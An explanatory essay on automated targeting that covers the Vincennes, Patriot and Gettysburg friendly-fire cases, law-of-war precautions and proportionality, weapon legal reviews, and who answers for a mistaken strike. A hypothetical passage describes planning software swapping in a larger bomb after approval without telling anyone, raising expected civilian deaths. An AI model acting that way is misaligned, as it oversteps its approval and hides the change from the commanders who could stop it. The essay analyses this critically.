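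Officers' own descriptions of how they review plans are less reliable. In the engine-fire experiment, pilots shut down an engine because of a single sign of fire, and just afterward sincerely said they would want more than one.

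## What did the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns show?

Experiments can't reproduce the pressure of combat, but official inquiries have reconstructed several real mistakes in detail. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner while the ship's computers were recording accurate data about the plane. In 2003 American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet after mistaking each for an enemy missile.

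### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

At 10:17 a.m. on July 3, 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off on a routine trip to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airliners and military aircraft. *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines a powerful radar with computers that track objects and guide missiles, detected the plane at 47 nautical miles. About seven minutes later, Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles killed all 290 people aboard.

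The Navy recovered the ship's data tapes, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew said. The table draws on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

| | What the crew reported | What Aegis recorded | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
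| Identification code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only code 6760, in a mode that civilian and military aircraft both use | A signal from another aircraft at the airport |
| Height and speed | Falling toward 7,800 feet at about 445 knots | Climbing past 12,000 feet at about 380 knots | Stress and expectation, or a distance mistaken for a height |
| Route | Veering into an attack position | A nearly steady course inside its air corridor | The plane was about three miles off the centerline, where the crew expected airliners to fly |

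The military code came from a separate device, which queried aircraft at whatever range the operator set. The operator selected the airliner as it took off but left the range set to the airport for almost 90 seconds. Radio signals were traveling unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground may have answered. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague added the label "F-14" to the large display. A standing order already required the crew to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

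The reports of falling height are harder to explain. They came mainly from one petty officer, whose own console would have shown a steady climb. Medical experts Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out the distance, which was falling, and others might have mistaken it for the height. The inquiry never settled the question.

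The screens made the mistake harder to catch. The large displays in front of Rogers showed the plane's position, course and speed, but could not show its height in real time. Only small readouts at the consoles showed it, and Rogers usually left those to others. His air defense adviser had one directly in front of him, but passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

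Poor training and organization made things worse. Rogers had rearranged the team so that this adviser also had to handle radio reports to headquarters, while an inexperienced officer coordinated the ship's air defense. In the last few minutes, a missile operator pressed the same request button more than 20 times, but the system kept blocking the request because the coordinator hadn't completed the authorization. The coordinator kept pressing "engage" when the console was prompting him to select a weapon.

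One officer noticed the plane climbing, jumped up and told Rogers it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. He held fire when the plane soon reached the 20-mile point, where he had permission to shoot. But it was still heading toward him and had not answered any warnings, probably because its pilots weren't listening to the emergency frequency.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

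The inquiry contradicts some later papers, which say that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew overruled it. Kahn and colleagues' description of the case as algorithm aversion would fit those papers' version. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. The radar operators could not tell how big the plane was. Code 6760 was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove the plane was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used that mode and sometimes followed commercial routes.

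Neither algorithm aversion nor automation bias is a good description of what happened. Aegis held data from which a person could have worked out that the plane was probably an airliner, but it did not display that conclusion, so the crew had no such advice to reject. They first trusted one device's reading too readily, then trusted each other's reports without checking them against the data.

The reviewers disagreed about whether accurate reports would have saved the plane. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it made much difference, given the gunboats, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time. Crowe's view seems the weakest, because Fogarty's report calls altitude one of the most useful signs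 that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

Crowe at first repeated the crew's version of events in public. He announced that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

At 2:48 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of a Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They queried its identity, got no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

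The mistake began with the classification, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Patriot's software recognized hostile missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria were very broad because they had to cover many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. As with the weight on civilian harm in the earlier example, the people who set the criteria had made part of the decision in advance, far from the battery.

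The Tornado carried equipment that could answer an identification query with an encrypted code, and an answer would have prevented the launch. But the equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used, though these would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in that mode.

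The battery was also nearly isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery. The inquiry calls this isolation "autonomous" operation. The crew decided to fire, but a reader could easily think the system fired by itself from FlightGlobal's (2004) report that it was "operating in autonomous mode".

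They had about a minute to do so. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew followed their rules of engagement. Although they were in the loop, they had little to judge by except the symbol on the screen.

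### The F/A-18 and the 4,000-to-1 problem

On April 2, 2003, Patriots shot down an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public knows much less about this case. The summary Central Command published did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings.

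The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's record over the whole war. It judged the defense against missiles a substantial success, but found three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defense systems shared much less data than people assumed. Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and operators were trained to trust the software.

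That protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. With so much friendly traffic, even very accurate software will raise many false alarms relative to real ones. If the software mistook 1 in 10,000 flights for a missile, it would classify 99.99% of flights correctly but still raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

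The actual result was close to that. Patriots fired at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of their targets was friendly.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on experience as an Army Ranger platoon leader to argue that autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace, where telling targets apart is "straightforward". The shootdowns suggest this is too optimistic where civilian or friendly traffic is heavy. They do not weaken Ramos's main argument that software is much less suited to close combat on the ground.

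### Would more human control have helped?

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control. That makes sense for the Tornado shootdown, because a crew with more time and a wider view of the airspace might have doubted the symbol on their screen. But the officers on *Vincennes* already had a great deal of control, and they themselves mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter.

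Automatic fire might not have saved Flight 655 either. If software had applied the standing order, treated every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy, and fired at any that kept approaching without answering, it would have shot down the airliner even though it had the correct altitude.

The inquiries recommended specific changes to displays and training. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested marking each contact as "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty also wanted missile exercises to include drones that flew like airliners and sent civilian codes, so that crews would practice holding fire. The British board's criticism of Patriot training supports the same change, since a crew whose practice targets are all hostile has little reason to doubt that the next contact is hostile too.

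These few cases cannot show whether crews more often trust a wrong classification or misread good data. Investigators studied them because people died, and no comparable record exists of crews who correctly ignored a false alarm. The cases also don't provide an error rate for newer software, which may learn to recognize targets from examples rather than use criteria that people programmed, as Patriot did. All three crews believed they were defending against an immediate attack, which is rarely true of an officer reviewing a strike on a fuel dump.

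Even the causes are partly uncertain, because the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to determine them and its full report is secret. No official finding appears to establish how automated systems were used in a more recent friendly-fire shootdown, during the 2026 war with Iran.

### When the sensor, classifier and launcher are in different units

Most of the people who handled the evidence about Flight 655 worked in one room on *Vincennes*, yet the label "F-14" still became separated from the doubtful reading it was based on. In a kill web, the unit that fires may receive only the label, without the reading behind it.

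In 1988, the crew of *Vincennes* told the regional commander in Bahrain that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and asked for his agreement to fire. He agreed, provided they warned the aircraft first. His flagship had no usable live data link, so he could not check the identification. The attack now had a second commander's approval, but there was no new evidence that the aircraft was an F-14.

Meanwhile, the ship's computers were sending the correct altitude to other ships. On USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away, operators watched the plane climb, and some took it for a civilian flight. The frigate's captain judged it no threat. *Sides* had just come under Rogers's tactical control, but the U.S. Department of Defense's published timeline records no message passing these judgments to *Vincennes*. If the network had shared operators' doubts as well as their sensor data, Rogers's screen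 might have shown "possibly civilian" beside "F-14".

Shared networks also have to keep track of which object is which. *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that *Sides* was using. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly jet more than 100 miles away, and an operator on *Vincennes* briefly called up that jet's data. The inquiry concluded that no mix-up had occurred on the data link. But an officer who asked about 4474 at that moment, meaning the airliner, would have received accurate data about the jet instead.

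The Tornado case supports connecting units more closely, because the battery knew too little about the aircraft around it. Units would also have to share the reasons for a classification. "No reply" may mean an enemy missile, a friendly jet with a broken transmitter or a battery without the right codes. If an Army launcher receives only "hostile, no reply" from another service's radar, its crew can't tell which it is.

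Newer networks have not removed this problem. On December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another after mistaking both for anti-ship missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had repeatedly lost its tactical data link in the preceding days and hours. The ship's identification data also sometimes failed to match tracks from the shared sensor network, and the sailors on duty did not know the identification system wasn't working.

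The Navy's investigators still called the captain's decision wrong, given all the information available to him. The crew had also had little practice with the rest of the group, operating with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. Navy officials later said that the identification fault extended well beyond the cruiser. If a second ship had the same fault, its identification of the jet as a missile would have been weak confirmation.

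## Who makes the legal judgments when software plans the attack?

The law of war requires the people behind an attack to check what they are attacking, limit harm to civilians and stop if the attack turns out to be unlawful. It does not require commanders to be right about every target. Software can do much of the work these duties involve, but the duties bind only people. When a program replaces most of a planning staff, the few officers who remain take over legal judgments that a larger group used to share.

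### The rules and the people they bind

The main treaty is the 1977 *Additional Protocol I*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) sets out the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 repeats this rule and adds several duties that lawyers call precautions in attack.

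| Duty | Article 57 | Customary rule | Who must act, in the treaty's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify that the target is a military objective | 2(a)(i) | 16 | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" |
| Choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimize civilian harm | 2(a)(ii) | 17 | The same people |
| Refrain from a disproportionate attack | 2(a)(iii) | 14, 18 | The same people |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | 2(b) | 19 | Not specified |
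| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | 2(c) | 20 | Not specified |
| If several targets offer a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least | 3 | 21 | Not specified |

The third column uses the rule numbers from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of customary law, as does the ICRC's *Precautions in Attack*. Customary law comes from general practice that states accept as binding, so it also applies to states that never joined the treaty. According to the ICRC, the customary rules on attacks cover civil wars as well as wars between states.

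The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts similar duties. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, quoted in the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), requires combatants to take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to civilians and to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive. *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), which reprints part of the manual, cautions that the manual reflects the Pentagon's views and not an international consensus.

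"Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account. The CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* points out that some duties are not limited to what is feasible. An officer with two minutes may lawfully check less than one with an hour, but neither may order an attack that they expect to cause excessive harm.

The manual's first edition, from 2015, defined feasibility so loosely that a commander could skip a precaution if it would put the mission or the troops at greater risk. A critic on Just Security objected that this seemed to let the military kill civilians whenever sparing them carried any military risk. The Pentagon revised the manual in December 2016. Another Just Security article welcomed the revision's fuller discussion of precautions and its new sections on how commanders and subordinates share the assessment of proportionality.

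The treaty does not specify a rank for those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. At the port, they plainly include the officer with engagement authority and the staff who pick targets and weapons. Some states declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a particular level of command. A speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) saw no reason to read the text that way, and said the duty falls on whoever has the authority and practical ability to take the precaution.

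The United States similarly expects different people to perform different duties. A commander who controls the drones might decide whether another look at the target is feasible, while a unit on the ground delivers a warning. Everyone who carries out an attack must still show due regard for civilians. A rocket crew that receives only coordinates can verify little, but it can stop if it learns that the coordinates are those of a hospital.

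A program may plan an attack in the ordinary sense of the word, but in the American view the rules bind combatants and the parties to the conflict, not machines. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) adds that nobody has to program a machine to make legal assessments, since there are other ways to ensure that people use it lawfully. An engineer who left a default weight in the scoring formula was probably not planning "an attack", because no particular attack existed yet. Designers and developers are nonetheless responsible for any decisions of their own that the law of war governs, according to the United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020). (Whether anyone could face punishment is a separate matter.)

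### Checking the target

Before approving a strike on the launcher in the wood, an officer must do everything feasible to verify that it is a launcher. Software can compare the drone image with thousands of others, check the coordinates against a no-strike list and find every earlier report about the same spot. A program may do these factual checks better than a tired analyst, but someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to approve the strike.

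Courts judge such decisions by what a reasonable commander would have concluded at the time. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The United States likewise requires a good-faith assessment of the information available, and rules out judging the decision by facts that emerged later. This standard protects an officer whom the enemy deceived, but not one who skipped an easy check.

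A reasonable commander doesn't have to understand the mathematics of a neural network. In the American view, whether a commander may rely on a program's assessment that something is a military objective depends on three factors:

- how often the program mistakes civilian objects for military ones
- whether the commander gives its assessment appropriate weight beside other information
- how urgent the decision is

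In its 2019 paper, the United States said, for example, that relying on the program in combat seems reasonable if it makes very few such mistakes and intelligence reports support its conclusion. It said reliance seems unreasonable if the program makes many such mistakes, the context contradicts its conclusion and there is no hurry, and that the officer should then seek more information first.

Both examples are easy because all three factors support the same answer. Suppose instead that a program with an excellent record flags a vehicle that nobody else has reported, and nothing suggests that the vehicle is about to move or fire. Another drone pass would take little time or effort, so it is feasible, and the duty to do "everything feasible" probably requires it, however good the program's record is.

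An officer can also misread the record. As with the Patriots' false alarms, a program that classifies 99% of trucks correctly can still flag more civilian trucks than launchers if launchers are rare. The approving officer therefore needs to know what share of the flagged vehicles in that province are launchers.

*The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* explains that a reasonable decision also requires a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods, the remaining uncertainties and the other possible explanations. A human analyst who follows professional standards should be able to supply all of these, but a label such as "launcher, 92%" supplies almost none of them. The screen should at least show who or what reported the vehicle, when someone last checked the site and what else the object might be. Press accounts attribute the strike on the school in Minab to outdated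 intelligence, which a high confidence score would not have revealed.

The US Department of Defense changed its policy on doubtful targets in July 2023, in what appears to be the latest edition of its manual. Under the older wording, which Lawfare reproduces, customary law contained no presumption that a person or object is civilian. The manual now describes a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It also affirms that commanders may act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

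The manual still sets no fixed standard of proof, and it allows commanders to attack despite some doubt. Software that proposes targets, however, needs a numerical threshold. Whoever sets it at 70% confidence, for example, decides how much doubt is acceptable at that stage. An officer who doesn't know the threshold can't tell how much checking is left to do.

### Choosing the weapon

Planners must look for a less harmful way to attack even when the expected harm would not be excessive. A large kill web makes this easier because it has more weapons to choose from, and software can search them all. Suppose one weapon in five has a warhead small enough to spare the farm near the launcher, and the weapons in range are a random mix. A unit with five weapons in range has a 67% chance of having at least one suitable weapon, while a web with thirty has a 99.9% chance.

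More options also make the duty more demanding. A commander with only a large bomb may be able to argue that nothing smaller was feasible. That argument fails if a suitable rocket was available on the network and the commander could have requested it.

People still have to decide whether the smaller weapon is a feasible choice. It may be the last one available, and the staff may want to save it for a target beside a hospital tomorrow. Using it may mean sending a crew within range of the enemy radar. A program can list these drawbacks, but the commander must decide how much extra danger soldiers should accept to protect a farmer's family.

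The approving officer needs to see the least harmful weapon that could achieve the attack's aim and, if the software recommends a different one, the reason why. If a filter leaves that weapon off the short list, whoever set the filter has made the choice that Article 57 assigns to the people planning the attack.

The same applies to the choice between targets. If planners could protect the port about as well by destroying the launcher's resupply truck on an empty road as by bombing the launcher, they should attack the truck. Software can suggest this only if its instructions include the purpose of the attack.

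### Why a casualty limit does not settle proportionality

Software can estimate how many people are in a building, how far a blast will reach and how many of those people it is likely to kill or injure. It may do so better than a planner with a paper chart. But harm is only one part of the proportionality rule, which also requires a judgment of the military advantage the commander expects from the particular attack. That judgment depends on the commander's plan and what the enemy is doing.

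The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* cautions against picturing the proportionality rule as a balanced scale. Civilian harm isn't automatically unlawful because someone estimates that it slightly outweighs the military advantage. The attacker must evaluate both and ensure that the harm would not be excessive relative to the advantage. A score cannot settle whether the harm is excessive, because there is no agreed unit for comparing the two.

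Armed forces sometimes use a simpler tool, a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, which is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs a higher commander's approval. It is a sensible way to send hard cases to senior people but a poor test of legality, as these three cases show with a limit of five.

| Attack | Expected casualties | Military advantage | Under the limit | Under the law |
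|---|---|---|---|---|
| A launcher about to fire at ships full of troops | 6 | Very large | Too high | May be lawful |
| A damaged launcher that needs months of repair | 4 | Small | Acceptable | Probably excessive |
| A working launcher, when a harmless and equally good weapon is available | 1 | Large | Acceptable | Unlawful, because planners passed over the safer weapon |

The last case fails because, as the ICRC explains, civilian harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and the expected harm was not excessive. A casualty limit doesn't test whether the attacker took precautions, and it is a bad test of whether the expected harm was excessive. Even if lawyers could measure military advantage in points and agreed that each point justified one casualty, a limit of five would be right only for attacks worth exactly five points.

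Two of the officers who described Lavender to Yuval Abraham said that, early in the war in Gaza, the army had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant. The military replied that its procedures require an individual assessment for each target. If the officers were right, the limit depended partly on a militant's rank but not on what that person was doing or whether killing them that night would achieve anything.

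Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that over-reliance on computational models could displace the contextual judgment that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. A limit of five civilian casualties can easily have this effect, because officers may start to treat four as acceptable and stop asking what the attack is for.

Checking each attack against a casualty limit also obscures the total. Forty attacks with one expected casualty each would all pass, although the planners expect forty casualties. The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately, but Article 57 requires constant care for civilians throughout military operations. A commander can hardly take that care without seeing the running total.

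For each attack, the approving officer should therefore see the expected harm as a range, who the civilians are likely to be, and the reason for attacking now. A person who knows the plan should supply that reason. If the software enters "high-value target" for every launcher, the officer has only a generic label to weigh against the expected harm to a particular farm.

### Warning civilians and calling off an attack

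Software can find out which houses are within range of a blast, draft a warning in the right language and send it to every phone in the area. A commander has to decide whether circumstances permit the warning. A commander can usually warn people near a fuel dump, because it can't be moved, but warning people near a mobile launcher would give its crew time to drive away.

Replanning can make a warning useless. Suppose the staff tells residents that an attack will come at six, and the software then moves it to four because a tanker aircraft is free earlier. People who trusted the warning may still be at home. An officer reviewing the change should see any warning the force has issued and whether the new plan is consistent with it.

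The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies once it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. It therefore matters most after approval, when the officer may have moved on to the next plan. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law speaker described precautions as a continuous obligation that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it. Software is well suited to this constant watching and could, for example, follow the drone video and raise an alarm if a school bus stopped beside the launcher.

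The alarm helps only if it reaches someone who can stop the weapon, and that person is often outside the drone's unit. The force has to decide in advance who receives the alarm and whether the rocket battery should hold fire while that person considers it. If the target is a fuel dump, the battery should hold fire.

### When the software changes the weapon

Suppose the commander approves a strike on the launcher with a rocket that has a small warhead. Planners expect one civilian casualty at the farm. An enemy drone destroys the rocket battery before it can fire. The software then assigns an aircraft with a larger bomb to the same target and now estimates six civilian casualties.

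The original approval no longer settles the legal question. The commander judged that one casualty would not be excessive in relation to the advantage of destroying the launcher. Six might not be excessive either, if the launcher is about to fire at ships full of troops, but nobody has made that judgment, and it doesn't follow from the judgment about one casualty.

The change affects two duties, each requiring a different comparison. While both weapons were available, planners had to compare them with each other. The bomb might have raised the chance of destroying the launcher from 70% to 90%, but with five more expected casualties, so a careful planner would probably have kept the rocket. With the battery gone, the proportionality question is whether six expected casualties are excessive in relation to a 90% chance of destroying the launcher. The bombing could be proportionate, even though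 choosing the bomb over the rocket an hour earlier would have been unlawful.

Before answering that question, someone must look for another way to limit the harm. For example, a second battery with the same small warhead might be ready in 20 minutes. If the launcher is likely to stay in the wood, waiting is feasible, and dropping the larger bomb now would breach the duty to minimize harm. If its crew is already raising a missile to fire, waiting probably isn't feasible.

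The officer also needs to know what the six represents. It could mean six people certain to be in the farmhouse, or a 10% chance of hitting a bus with 60 passengers. Both give an expected harm of six, but in the second case the aircraft could wait for the bus to pass.

The new judgment belongs to someone who has authority to order an attack with the larger bomb and can get this information. That may be the original commander or a subordinate with delegated authority. The aircrew can normally rely on a commander's assessment of an approved plan, but here no commander has assessed the new plan. A pilot who knows that the commander approved a small warhead should ask before releasing the larger bomb.

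The software should stop and ask for approval when its estimate rises from one to six. If it switches weapons without telling anyone, no one who could cancel the attack will know about the greater harm. The request should show both weapons, both estimates, the reason for the change, any slower alternative and how long the officer has to decide.

A commander could also deal with the change in advance. The order might permit a strike on this launcher before six o'clock with a weapon expected to cause up to six civilian casualties, if no smaller weapon can arrive before the launcher fires. Unlike a general casualty limit, this order reflects the commander's consideration of this particular target and the military advantage of striking it. The order covers proportionality as long as the facts stay the same, and its condition about smaller weapons covers the choice of means.

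Blanchard and Bruun warn, however, that legal assessments made before an autonomous weapon is activated can become obsolete if the surroundings change or the weapon operates for a long time. The same is true of a standing permission to switch weapons, because three more families may be sheltering at the farm by evening. One view at UN talks on autonomous weapons was that human judgment must be close in time to the attack to be meaningful (United Nations, 2019). States have not agreed on that as a rule, but putting a short expiry time on the permission would be a practical way for a commander to follow it.

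### Does delegation weaken these duties or strengthen them?

*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) challenges the common view that this software only helps people and so needs less attention than autonomous weapons. The law requires attention to a particular place and time, but a program offers probabilities based on data from other places and times. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on such advice erodes the law's precautionary character. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* mentions reports from Gaza suggesting that decision aids can sometimes increase unlawful harm, partly by encouraging people to rely on unverified output.

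The United States, by contrast, has argued that autonomous functions can help forces take precautions in attack. Its examples include counter-battery radar, which locates the source of incoming shells so that artillery can return fire accurately. Software can also log every step for investigators, flag unusual attacks for review and improve through updates. In the American view, using a reliable autonomous function could count as a feasible precaution, so a commander who had one and did not use it might have to justify that choice.

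The disagreement is more about what the law requires than about what software can do. Many delegations at the UN talks held that only humans can comply with the law of war. Another reading is that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, so a machine that did it as well as a person would satisfy the article.

The second reading is fairly convincing for verification. Investigators can later find out whether a vehicle was a launcher or a farm truck, so testers can compare a program's error rate with an analyst's. The reading is much less convincing for proportionality. Whether six casualties were "excessive" is not a fact that investigators can later discover, so nobody can show that a program judges this better than a commander. But the law can require that a person make the judgment for reasons they can explain.

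Better data can improve that judgment, but only if officers have the time and support to use it. A legal adviser who knows the software might ask why the safer weapon is missing from the list. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) argues that the Pentagon has weakened the posts and mechanisms meant to ensure compliance with the law of war over the past year. It responds to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint on March 2 about "stupid rules of engagement". If that is right, American commanders may be getting faster planning tools but less legal help.

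### Does Article 36 cover planning software?

Lawyers can examine the software before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful to use in some or all circumstances. That phrase plainly covers a bomb, but it is less clear whether it covers a program that recommends bombs.

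The Red Cross, as Blanchard and Bruun summarize its view, counts a decision aid as a "means" of warfare if it is built into a weapon platform, and as a "method" if it influences how forces use their weapons. On this broad view, the port's planning tool needs a legal review even if it runs on a laptop with no connection to any launcher. This reading seems fair, because a force that lets software match its weapons to targets is fighting in a new way. But Blanchard and Bruun note that states and experts have yet to address the legal review of such tools systematically.

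The United States is not bound by Article 36 and does not regard it as customary law. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) explains that the US military has still reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, and that the Pentagon's Directive 5000.01 now requires these reviews. They assess whether a weapon could be used lawfully, and are separate from the senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09.

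American legal reviews of weapons could cover planning software indirectly. In its 2020 commentary, the United States recommended reviewing weapons that are being modified, and existing weapons when a new concept for using them differs significantly from the one lawyers originally considered. Connecting the port's program to a rocket battery looks like a modification, and letting it replace a rocket with a bomb after approval looks like a new concept of use. But these reviews are only recommended, and a program manager could argue that a staff tool changes nothing about the bomb.

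Almost any planning tool would pass a review that asked only whether it could ever be used lawfully, so the conditions that lawyers attach would be more useful than a pass. The United States recommends that reviewers advise developers on ways to reduce civilian harm. Reviewers of the port's program could require it to display the least harmful weapon that would work, and to return a plan to an officer whenever the expected harm rises.

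Such conditions may soon be out of date. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing a new version of a machine-learning system can take longer than building the next one, and that a small change in the training data can alter the system's behavior in hard-to-trace ways. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies to review systems during development. Because companies could reject the advice, the arrangement would be quicker to accept but also easier to ignore.

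After delivery, a unit could also turn off the request for approval without the company's advisers seeing it, so reviewers would need to specify which settings a unit may change.

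## Who answers when a software-assembled kill chain errs?

Even if lawyers attach conditions to the port's program, it will sometimes help kill the wrong people. Survivors may want punishment, compensation or at least a truthful account. If a map agency, a software company, a headquarters and a missile battery each supplied part of the attack, it may be hard to find one person who did enough wrong to answer for it.

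### One mistaken strike, six people

Suppose the headquarters attacks a building that it takes for an enemy barracks. The building became a clinic four years ago, but the map database still lists its old use. A classifier, software that sorts objects into types, labels the ambulances outside as military trucks. The ranking rule gives extra points when two sources agree, so the building comes third on a list of forty targets. An officer approves the whole list in ten minutes. A missile crew from another service receives the coordinates and fires, killing eleven patients and nurses.

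| Person | What they knew | What they controlled | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map analyst | Many entries were years old | Which entries to recheck first | Nobody had reported a change at this building |
| Classifier's developer | The model sometimes confused ambulances with trucks | Training data and written warnings | The manual gave the error rate |
| Staff officer who wrote the ranking rule | Two sources are usually better than one | The bonus for agreement | Nobody had explained how the classifier worked |
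| Approving officer | The building's label and rank | Whether to approve, refuse or ask for more | There were 15 seconds per target and no sign of a clinic |
| Missile crew | The coordinates and the time to fire | Whether to fire | The order looked valid |
| Commander | The program's average error rate and the pace of approvals | The number of reviewers and their time | The program had done well in tests |

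The least visible mistake is in the ranking rule, where the staff officer's bonus counts one stale map entry as two pieces of evidence. Suppose the map and the classifier are each wrong about one building in ten. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about only one building in a hundred. But this classifier uses the map as an input, so it tends to repeat the map's mistakes. If it always did, both would be wrong about one in ten.

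People usually deserve blame for a harm only if they helped cause it, knew or should have known of the danger, and could have acted differently. All six people contributed to this strike, but the missile crew had no reason to suspect a clinic. The developer knew that the classifier used the map but had never seen the ranking rule. The staff officer knew the rule but not the classifier's inputs. The approving officer could have refused to clear forty targets in ten minutes, though a superior might have overruled the refusal.

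The commander has the weakest defense of the six, having known how little time the officer had. But setting a reckless pace is different from deciding to bomb a clinic, and a court might not convict any of them.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

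Thompson rejected two common solutions. One puts responsibility on whoever is at the top of the hierarchy, who may have had little influence on the outcome. The other spreads it across the whole organization, which ignores the difference between an official who pushed for a bad decision and a clerk who objected to it.

Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Several people can then be responsible for the same deaths, and finding one of them guilty doesn't clear the others. Ignorance is a poor excuse for officials who should have expected the kind of mistake that occurred, even if they couldn't have foreseen the particular mistake.

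That last point counts against the port's commander, who did not know about the clinic but should have expected some wrong targets to pass a 15-second review. It counts less against the map analyst, who may have had ten thousand entries to check and no authority to hire help.

When people are judged separately, six may each be reprimanded for a modest lapse, but those reprimands together still seem an inadequate response to eleven deaths. One reply is that the organization also owes compensation and reform, because it combined the six people's work in this way.

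### Can software leave nobody responsible?

People ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them could predict and control what the machine would do. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that learns from experience may act in ways neither could predict. Blaming them would then be unfair, and there would be nobody else to blame.

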